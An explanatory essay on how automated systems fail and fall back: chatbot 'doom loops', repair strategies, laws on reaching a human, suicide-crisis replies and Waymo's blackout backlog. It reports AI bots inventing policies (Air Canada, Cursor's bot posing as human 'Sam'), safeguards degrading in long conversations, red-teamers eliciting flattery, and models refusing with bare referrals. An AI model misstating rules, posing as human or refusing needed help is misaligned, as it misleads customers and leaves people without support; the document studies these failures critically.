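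When a chatbot says "Please try again", rewording the request won't help if it isn't on the chatbot's list. Every new attempt scores too low and brings back the same message. The CFPB calls this a "doom loop". One person complained that a debt collector's chat service kept telling customers to log in, although this person had no account. Another had a credit card payment due that day, went round in circles with a virtual assistant, and expected a late fee. Such complaints don't measure how common the problem is, but they show that a harmless-looking message can cost someone money.

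Software can break the loop by counting failures and switching to a different response after the first or second. Researchers have tested what that response should be.

### What people prefer when a bot misunderstands

In *Resilient Chatbots*, Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared eight *repairs*, or ways a chatbot can respond to a misunderstanding. In their banking example, the customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, but the bot's best guess is that the customer wants to add a new card.

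| Repair | What the bot does | What some participants disliked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top response | Acts on its best guess without mentioning any doubt | Rude, and may start something unwanted |
| Repeat | Says it didn't understand and asks again | No help with rephrasing |
| Confirmation | Asks whether its best guess is right | An extra step |
| Options | Lists several guesses, plus "none of the above" | Clutter and more reading |
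| Handover | Transfers the customer to a person | Waiting, sometimes for no good reason |
| Keyword highlighting | Marks the words that led to its guess | Wordy and unattractive |
| Keyword confirmation | Names those words and asks whether it understood | A longer conversation |
| Unknown words | Marks the words it didn't understand | Looks less competent |

Participants read two versions of a conversation that differed only in the repair and chose the one they preferred. The customer's second attempt worked in half of the conversations and failed in the other half. The team excluded 137 people who failed attention checks, leaving 203 who made eight choices each, or 1,624 in all.

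Nobody compared every possible pair, so the team used a Bradley–Terry model to combine the choices into a ranking. The model gives each repair a strength, and the chance that people prefer repair A to repair B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, the model predicts that people will choose A three times out of four.

People clearly preferred being offered options to each of the other seven repairs. They liked having less to type, and one participant preferred a list to a bot that kept "stringing me along". Marking the words the bot didn't understand came second. The remaining repairs were harder to rank, partly because their order depended on whether the customer's second attempt worked. Handing over to a person came last when that attempt worked but second when it failed, even though the person in that scenario didn't solve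 the problem immediately.

This suggests offering a short list of options after the first failure and a person after the second. But the researchers had fixed the customer's second message and the outcome in advance, so the experiment measured which repair people liked, not which one solved more problems. A list helps only if it includes the right option, and for an unusual request it often won't.

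The best repair may also depend on the request. *Conversational repair strategies to cope with errors and breakdowns* (2023), a study of customer-service chatbots, found hints of this in participants' written comments. In *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024), a study of a robot wellbeing coach, participants chose one or more suitable responses to each of 12 mistakes, such as a misunderstanding or a generic question. A brief apology got 48 votes, doing nothing 32, an empathic response 15, instructions 10 and a technical explanation 6. Explanations did much better with the bank's chatbot, probably because they helped the customer rephrase a request, whereas a coaching conversation can move on after a mistake.

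Research on bots built on language models has turned to repairing mistakes after the bot has given an answer. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) studied whether people prefer rote, empathic or explanatory apologies from such bots. The most relevant evidence on repairs that prevent the mistake still comes from the merchants' shop assistant described earlier.

### Why language models need a different trigger

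A language model doesn't need a list of intents. It writes its reply one word fragment at a time and can respond plausibly to almost any message, including questions the company never prepared for. It would very probably understand the request about the daughter's card. But this process has no equivalent of "no intent scored above 0.6", so the apology has no trigger unless developers build one.

Classic bots often misinterpreted the question, and the customer could see that. A language model usually interprets the question correctly but may lack the company's rules, so its typical failure is to invent one. The customer doesn't see this error and so has no reason to ask for a person.

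### Air Canada and the refund that did not exist

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week, and was still asking for a partial refund in February 2023. An Air Canada employee then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides did not reach an agreement.

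In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the small claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

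The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the bot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. Rivers rejected a defence based on the airline's contract terms because the airline never submitted the relevant ones, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

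A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and a company that put its contract in evidence might do better. Still, the reasoning makes it hard for a company to fall back on a link or a line of small print.

The evidence doesn't establish that the bot made up its answer, although the case has become a standard example of AI doing so. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the bot worked, and the conversation took place nearly three weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The bot may have sent an incorrect answer that an employee had written in advance. If so, a confidence threshold would not have helped, because the bot had matched the question to the right topic.

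A safe reply would have copied the rule from the policy page: "We can't accept requests for a bereavement fare after you have travelled. Please call us before you book." If the bot could not retrieve the page, it could have written: "I can't confirm whether you can claim after travelling. Please ask an agent before you buy a ticket."

Moffatt phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount was. The employee quoted a fare of about 380 dollars, but there is no evidence that either of them mentioned claiming the discount after travel. Moffatt already had an answer about whether that was possible and no reason to doubt it.

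### Cursor and the login policy that did not exist

In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that switching computers logged them out. One of them emailed customer support and got a reply from "Sam", who described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". According to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), the user did not suspect that Sam was a bot. Others who read about the reply online took it as confirmation of a new policy.

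There was no such policy. Goldman (2025) writes in *A customer support AI went rogue* that users reported cancelling their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Truell said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

This silent failure harmed the company as well as its customers. The user's email was a bug report that engineers could have used. But the bot described the logouts as a deliberate feature, so neither the customer nor anyone reading the exchange had an obvious reason to look for a fault.

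A safe reply would have been: "I'm an AI assistant. I can't find a rule that limits how many devices you can use, so this may be a fault. I've sent your report to our support team, and your case number is 4417." The case number has to be real, so the bot's software must open a case before it sends the message.

Developers can require any reply about company policy to quote a passage from the company's documents, and have separate software check that the passage exists. If it doesn't, the software blocks the reply and opens a case, without relying on the model to do so. That would probably have stopped the invented login rule. It would not have stopped Air Canada's bot if the mistake was in a document the airline had approved, so someone also has to make sure that the documents agree with each other.

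A bot that doesn't invent answers can still fail customers by repeating itself. Another Cursor customer, Melanie Warrick, told Goldman about an error message that never cleared. Support sent the same canned response several times, and Warrick stopped using the tool.

### Laws on reaching a person

Spain has one of the most detailed laws. Law 10/2025 (BOE (2025), consolidated text) bans companies from using automated systems as their only form of customer service. A chatbot must let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation. Companies must answer 95 per cent of these requests in under three minutes on average, and they may not cut customers off because the wait is long. They must also give customers a case identifier and a written receipt for complaints and for queries that need further work.

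The law covers essential services such as energy, water, passenger transport and post, whatever the company's size. It also covers other businesses with at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Finance and telecommunications have their own rules, which take priority. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide from the certification firm Kiwa.

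California's Right to Human Customer Service Act became law on 28 September 2026, as CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) records, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. When a customer asks for a person, the company must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a conversation within one business day, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The company may not present its chatbot as human, which would have ruled out "Sam" at a company covered by the law. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

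In March the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected that the five-minute limit in an earlier, stricter draft was too rigid. The final version is easier for companies to meet, but a next-day appointment does little to help someone whose card payment is due today.

The United States has no general federal right to reach a person in customer service. The CFPB warns in its report that banks may break existing law if a chatbot gives wrong information or fails to recognise that a customer is disputing a charge, but it says the report creates no new obligations. The bureau later planned a rule against customer-service "doom loops", and Consumer Reports responded with recommendations. In August 2026, Elliott (2026) was still asking, in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, why the federal government had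 left customers trapped while states passed laws. Davy (2026) reports in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* that New York City has proposed rules that would require a simple way to reach a person and require automated help to be relevant.

European Union law bars companies from making a chatbot their only point of contact, but it gives consumers no right to reach a person that applies in every industry, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2*. The planned Digital Fairness Act could add one. In August 2026 the law firm Heuking (2026) wrote that the European Commission planned to propose the act in the last quarter of the year and had not yet published a draft. Wilson (2026), in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, reports that Ireland's Department of Finance is already implementing a narrower right in Irish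 law. The department's involvement suggests that this right covers financial services, although Wilson describes it as a right for shoppers.

### The case for automation

Most companies don't use chatbots to trap people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609* (2026), an analysis written for California's legislators, accepts that bots handle large numbers of routine questions quickly, cheaply and at any hour. Someone checking a shop's opening times at midnight is better off with a bot than with a call centre that opens at nine. Bots that answer routine questions also give staff more time for difficult ones.

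Business groups argue that strict time limits could backfire. CalChamber (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, warned during the debate over the state's law that the requirements would raise costs, put stress on employees and make service worse. It also objected that the bill covered free services as well as paid ones. The concern about staff is reasonable, because a company that must answer within minutes needs spare workers for busy periods, and if it doesn't hire them, the existing ones will have to rush. Waymo had a similar problem on a larger scale when its cars all needed human help during a blackout.

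Banks replied to the CFPB that bots complement human representatives, who remain available, according to *Banking industry pushes back on CFPB's warning over use of AI chatbots*. That answers the criticism only where customers can reach those representatives. One person who complained to the CFPB had spent two weeks trying to reach a live representative about a credit report while a mortgage refinancing was on hold.

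The main weakness in the companies' case is that they measure their own savings more carefully than their customers' losses. Many track a *deflection rate*, the share of requests that never reach staff. *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, an article by the software vendor Unless, points out that this rate also rises when a customer gives up and leaves. A better measure would be whether the customer's problem was still unsolved a week later.

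The CFPB cites an industry estimate that a chatbot saves about 70 US cents per conversation. At the exchange rate of early 2024, the Air Canada award used up the savings from roughly 850 conversations. But few people spend over a year pursuing 650 dollars. If most misled customers never claim, a wrong answer costs the company much less than it costs its customers, and a company that considers only its own losses when deciding how sure the bot must be to answer will let it guess too often. Competition may not correct this, because customers usually discover how bad the service is only after they have signed up, and borrowers often can't choose the company that collects their mortgage payments.

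### What a handover should pass on

Reaching a person doesn't help much if the customer has to start again. In another CFPB complaint, a chat agent told a customer that a dispute was open and that a credit would arrive within 48 hours. The credit did not arrive. A second agent confirmed that nobody had opened the dispute, made the same promises and could not give a case number. The customer was talking to a third agent while writing the complaint.

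A handover that prevents this would give the member of staff:

- the customer's request in the customer's own words, with any deadline;
- the account or order details that the software has already checked;
- the full conversation, including anything the bot promised;
- the reason the bot stopped, such as a missing document or a request it isn't allowed to carry out;
- a case number that the customer also has.

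This list is a judgment based on cases like these, and an experiment might show that some items matter more than others. The full conversation seems especially important because a summary written by a language model, though quicker to read, can leave out or misreport the sentence that misled the customer. If Air Canada's employee had seen the bot's reply during the phone call, the employee could have corrected it before Moffatt bought a ticket.

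The customer needs information too. An earlier California Legislature analysis describes a version of the state's bill that would have required companies to estimate the wait, offer an appointment and let the customer choose between text, email and telephone. If the company honestly estimates a 40-minute wait, a customer with a payment due today can decide whether to wait or try a branch.

The person who takes over also needs the authority to act. The CFPB warns that highly scripted staff can be as inflexible as chatbots, recognising a dispute only when the customer uses particular words. Spain's law lets a dissatisfied customer ask for a supervisor during the same call. If none is free within three minutes, the company may instead call back later the same working day.

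## Scripted messages to users at risk of suicide

Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die may be in immediate danger, and may not be able to wait for a call back as a customer with a billing problem usually can. A common fallback is a prewritten message with the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom.

Responding to users at risk of suicide is probably the best use of a scripted reply. A badly worded answer could contribute to a death, and clinicians can check every word of a fixed message in advance. The message also refers the user to a service with trained people on duty at all hours, whereas a bank chatbot's "please try again" offers no other source of help.

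But a phone number alone can feel dismissive, especially to someone who has just mentioned suicide for the first time. If they write again and get the same message, they have little reason to try a third time. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help.

### From detection to a phone call

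The software first has to detect that someone may be at risk, using either the chatbot's own language model or a *classifier*, a separate program that sorts messages into categories. Both make mistakes, partly because such messages are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or indirect signs of suicidal thoughts.

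Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of those messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million messages, it flags 450 of the 500 it should catch and about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in 23 is correct.

The steps an operator can reasonably take after a flag depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. A novelist asking about a character's death can ignore a kind sentence and a phone number, but would have good reason to object if the software locked the conversation or alerted a relative. It makes sense to show the message on weak evidence and keep the stronger steps for cases that a person has reviewed.

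According to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI trained ChatGPT's models to respond with empathy, refuse to give self-harm instructions and refer people to a local crisis line. Classifiers also blocked replies that broke the safety rules. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, and did not yet let adult users arrange for a friend or relative to be alerted.

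It added one in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate someone in advance:

1. Automated monitoring detects a possible serious risk of self-harm.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation.
3. Trained staff review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour.
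4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It includes no details of the chat.

Someone in immediate danger may need help in less than an hour, so the screen still has to show the crisis line. The feature also can't help people who never set it up, and the most isolated users may have nobody to nominate.

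### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. The company said that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

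When a model gets worse at following its safety rules during a long conversation, it is in a degraded mode that nobody chose. The failure is silent because the model keeps writing fluently. It may also affect the people who most need the safeguard, since someone in despair may keep talking for hours.

At the time, the referral to a crisis line was part of the model's trained behaviour, so it could weaken along with the rest of that behaviour in a long conversation. Separate software that checks each message works the same way on the three-hundredth message as on the third. However, if it reads only one message at a time, it can miss the significance of an ordinary-looking request that follows an hour of distress.

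OpenAI has since reported improvements. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then introduced *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updates improved safe responses by 50 per cent. In tests spanning several conversations, the improvement was 39 per cent for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

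OpenAI did not give the starting rates for these last two figures. A 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 60 to 90 per cent or from 20 to 30. The test conversations were also deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

There is little outside evidence on very long conversations. Rein and colleagues published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which people deliberately tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite respond badly. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting the model to flatter or agree with them when it shouldn't have. Each label applies to a whole conversation, so the labels don't show when the safeguards first failed.

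### How often chatbots reply well

In early tests, chatbots were both too permissive and too cautious. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* describes an August 2025 study of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *Psychiatric Services*. ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78 per cent of the time, yet the chatbots hesitated when people asked for therapeutic help. The versions tested are now well out of date.

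*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on about 3,250 social-media posts from three collections on suicide and self-harm. Most of the models were small or old, but one was the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another language model checked whether each reply engaged with the person and whether it had any of 29 faults, such as ignoring what the person had written or affirming a harmful belief. A reply that gave only a referral counted as a refusal.

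Without special instructions, Phi-4-mini refused 21 to 28 per cent of the time, depending on the collection, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 10 to 19 per cent. GPT-4o-mini refused less often, and the other five models seldom did. But faults were common even among models that rarely refused. On the Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 18 to 64 per cent across the models, and the main fault was inattention to what the person had said.

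DistressBench, from October 2026, covers newer models and more demanding conversations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user messages for 718 conversations, usually three per conversation. Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians rewrote nearly nine in ten of the items and added many more.

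The median score across 25 models was 71.4 per cent. Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick lowest, at 41.2 per cent. The clinicians' own example answers scored 98.7 per cent, but they had an advantage because they came from the same checklists. The table shows the results by type of checklist item, with the best score by any model on each.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
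| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the person to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at doing something useful. Even when a reply met every item for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step for directing the user to help in 35.3 per cent of conversations. Most of these conversations still offered some way to reach a person, but 18 per cent offered none in the final reply and 5.5 per cent offered none at any point.

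Fixed text could close part of this gap, because software can add a local helpline and a disclaimer to any reply. De-escalation is much harder to script, since it depends on what the person has just said.

Models scored 74.2 per cent on conversations with one user message and 68.5 per cent on those with several. The test scores only the final reply, so a model that gave the helpline number at the start and didn't repeat it could lose marks. This may explain part of the difference, which otherwise looks like more evidence of weakening. The scoring could also encourage developers to make models repeat the number in every message, which some users may find dismissive.

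In October 2025, OpenAI's updated GPT-5 met the company's own standards in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from it than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that replies that fell short of its standards had become 65 per cent less common in normal use. It had also begun moving some sensitive conversations to other models.

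The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so some experts would be unhappy with some of the replies even if the score were perfect.

### Refusing a request without turning the person away

If someone writes that they are thinking about suicide, a bare refusal might be, "I can't help with this. Please call 988." A reply that continues the conversation might be, "I'm glad you told me. That sounds very hard to carry alone. Are you in immediate danger? You can call or text 988 at any hour, and I can help you work out what to say."

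Both replies include the number. The second also responds to what the person said, asks about immediate safety and offers help with making the call. If the person asks for a way to harm themselves, the model should refuse to provide one and still offer the rest of this support.

Goel and colleagues tested what makes such a reply safer. When they told the models that the posts concerned suicide or self-harm, the models engaged more, but their replies were not reliably safer. Suppressing refusals directly, by altering the activations of two models, did not reliably make replies safer either, and in several cases made them riskier.

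Instructions that the researchers developed with clinicians reduced both faults and refusals. Under these instructions, the model should put immediate safety, crisis services and trusted people first when the danger is high, ask directly about safety when the danger is lower but still raised, and respond to ordinary distress with empathy and without unnecessary alarm. So the evidence favours staying in the conversation with clinical guidance, but doesn't support simply making a model more willing to talk.

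The experiment provides evidence only about the wording of replies. The posts came from existing collections and no one was waiting for an answer, so the experiment can't show whether a better reply makes anyone safer.

There is also a serious argument for stopping the conversation. Under a California bill, AB 1988, a chatbot would respond to a first credible sign of crisis with a supportive message, the 988 number and a warning. After a second sign within 72 hours, it would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. According to the bill text attached to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), a pause can interrupt rumination and reduce impulsivity, and chatbots are no substitute for human crisis support. Ending the conversation early also has some appeal if safeguards weaken as it gets longer.

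An earlier draft limited the pause to 20 minutes, but the amended bill sets no limit. If nobody is available to review the case at three in the morning, a person who has asked for help twice gets a fixed message and then no reply. The warning might also teach people to hide how they feel to keep talking. Rein and colleagues score an empty reply zero because they do not consider silence a safe default for someone in crisis. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) records that the bill passed the Assembly, but its author had three Senate committee hearings cancelled in June 2026.

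### SB 243 and newer laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

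The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but it exempts bots used only for customer service. It doesn't specify whether the conversation should continue after the referral, or what should happen if the user mentions suicide again.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 laws require companies to detect signs of suicide risk and refer users to help, and that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require stronger steps when the signs are severe or repeated. If someone still expresses suicidal thoughts after receiving the referral, Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot should intervene further. Sending the same message again would be hard to defend under that rule. Most of these laws, including Oregon's, take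 effect in 2027.

California enacted Adam's Law in September 2026, naming it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT was responsible for his death. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, and that most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027.

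Under California's *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), a company that determines a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies must alert parents, but the bill's text allows either step at that point.

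The law also addresses the weakening of safeguards. By default, it limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day. For users aged 16 and 17, a chatbot may by default draw on earlier conversations only if the company has effective protections against the "degradation" of its safety measures. These protections may include limits on conversation length.

From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. That count will be a poor measure of how many people got help, because false alarms and repeated messages both increase it. No published study appears to have measured how many users contact a crisis service after a chatbot refers them. Companies could start by counting how often people tap the call button and comparing different wordings of the message. Helplines could ask callers, when the moment is right, where they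 found the phone number.

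## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: when every car asks for help at once

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that may stop and send a question to a remote worker when their software is unsure. Like a crisis message that refers someone to a helpline, this helps only if somebody answers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led so many of the cars to send questions in one evening that the workers fell far behind.

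### What happened on 20 December

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that the car can cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply.

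Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the remote workers answer specific questions from a car's software, which can use or reject the advice. They don't watch the cars continuously or steer them. In February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That ratio, about one worker for every 43 cars, is plenty if a car seldom needs help.

Waymo at first refused to tell the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, how many cars had stopped. It called the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to the commission that 829 cars had spent time in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these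 stops, the car drove on by itself. Some later reports of "1,500 stalled robotaxis" confuse stops with cars.

The number of stops is only a rough guide to the backlog. It includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic jams, and a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency (SFMTA) filed it for itself and for the police, fire and emergency departments. The timeline combines the two filings.

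| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Noon | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the burning substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
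| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher phones Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about the cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

### Why the queue grew so fast

Passing difficult cases to people works well when those cases are rare and unrelated. Waymo has not published its own numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each with a 0.6 per cent chance of needing help in any given minute, makes 24 requests a minute on average, and the staff can clear 40. If the cars need help independently, more than 40 requests arrive in only about one minute in a thousand, and the staff catch up almost at once.

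Then a blackout raises each car's chance of needing help in a given minute to 1.5 per cent. Each car still rarely asks, but the staff now receive 60 requests a minute and can answer only 40, so the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 30 minutes, 600 requests are waiting. If the staff answer in order, a new request waits 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes.

Waymo took roughly 55 minutes to suspend service once requests surged. At that point in the imaginary case, the backlog is 1,100 requests and the wait is more than 27 minutes. If requests then fall back to 24 a minute, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 16 a minute, so they need another 69 minutes to clear it. The real figures were certainly different, and a real backlog would grow more slowly as it got longer, because a waiting car sends no new requests. But a slow recovery would help explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

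Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician, developed the theory of such queues for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. The simplest version treats the whole team as one very fast worker. If *a* requests arrive per minute and the team can clear *s*, then

average wait in minutes = (a ÷ s) ÷ (s − a).

With s = 40, the average wait is about 2 seconds at 24 requests a minute, 14 seconds at 36 and nearly a minute at 39. The formula stops working at 40 and above because the queue has no stable length. A company will therefore see very little warning in its average waits on ordinary days. The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, which isn't true when a power cut affects every car in the area at once.

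### The backup line failed too

Waymo has a hotline for police officers, firefighters and their dispatchers. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, because the blackout had pushed 911 calls to 3,978, compared with 2,785 on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives directly.

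SFCTA (2026), the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March city hearing, records Waymo's explanation that the surge in requests from cars also delayed answers on the hotline. The same surge was stalling cars and slowing the hotline that was supposed to help when a stalled car got in the way.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The SFMTA thinks these records miss many cases because staff were busy with the emergency, but it also says the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the blackout.

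First responders moved stalled cars in at least four of the incidents. Waymo knows of only two such cases, and its spokesperson said its roadside crews or tow trucks dealt with 62 more cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained at the hearing that first responders had become "default roadside assistance".

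The surge in requests doesn't explain every problem, because the car at the substation got in the firefighters' way nearly three hours before it began. Waymo also had six months' notice that the hotline could fail when the city needed it. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called it five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

More remote staff would not have protected the fleet against every effect of a power cut. The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, which implies that most requests got through. But if a larger disaster cut the cars off completely, no number of remote workers could help them.

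### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it is meant to reach a safe state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' new rules, describes this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A car parked at the kerb with its hazard lights on is a clear example.

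A car that stops in the middle of a junction may not be in a minimal risk condition. Fortune reported that other drivers had to swerve around stopped Waymos, which could cause a crash. A stopped car can also delay an ambulance, as one did that evening, and a definition that mentions only crashes doesn't cover that harm.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's standard definition should set a minimum that a stopped car must meet. The same standard sorts automated driving into levels: a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith suggests that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help when a human driver would not pause there. A level 3 car needs someone who can respond promptly, and there were too few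 such people on 20 December.

A short pause at a dark junction is harmless. Careful human drivers hesitate there too, and if a remote worker replies within seconds, nobody behind will notice. The danger is a wait with no limit. With a timer, the car could stop waiting after, say, 30 seconds, then cross if its own sensors showed a clear gap or otherwise pull over. In solid traffic it might be able to do neither, so a timer would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

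### Deciding which car to help first

When there aren't enough people to answer every request, someone has to decide which to answer first. Smith suspects that the driverless-car industry prioritizes requests badly, and that poor prioritization can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Pictures from the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival may waste a worker's time on a car that can't move until the one in front of it does.

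A better rule is to rank requests by benefit per minute of staff time. Suppose a routine confirmation takes 15 seconds and frees one car, while a complicated rescue takes two minutes and frees a car with 12 others stuck behind it. In two minutes, a worker can free eight cars through routine confirmations or 13 through the rescue, so the rescue should come first. If only five cars were stuck behind it, the rescue would free six, and the confirmations should come first. If an ambulance were stuck in the line, the rescue should come first in either case.

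Some requests shouldn't reach a person at all. When staff are limited, a comparison of AI and human accuracy like the one CoDoC makes for mammograms leaves out a cost, because every case sent to a person delays another. If a request would take *t* minutes and bring a benefit *b*, it is worth sending only when

b > w × t,

where *w* is the benefit a worker could produce in one minute on the best of the other waiting requests. On a quiet day *w* is zero, and even a check that rarely changes anything is worth making. During a blackout *w* is high, and the same check does more harm than good, because a car in greater need has to wait.

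Taken too far, this reasoning would let a car take a risk at a junction because the queue for help is long, just as Chow's rule could be used to excuse a chatbot's guesses when the help desk is understaffed. Giving the car better information is safer, because it then has less reason to ask for help.

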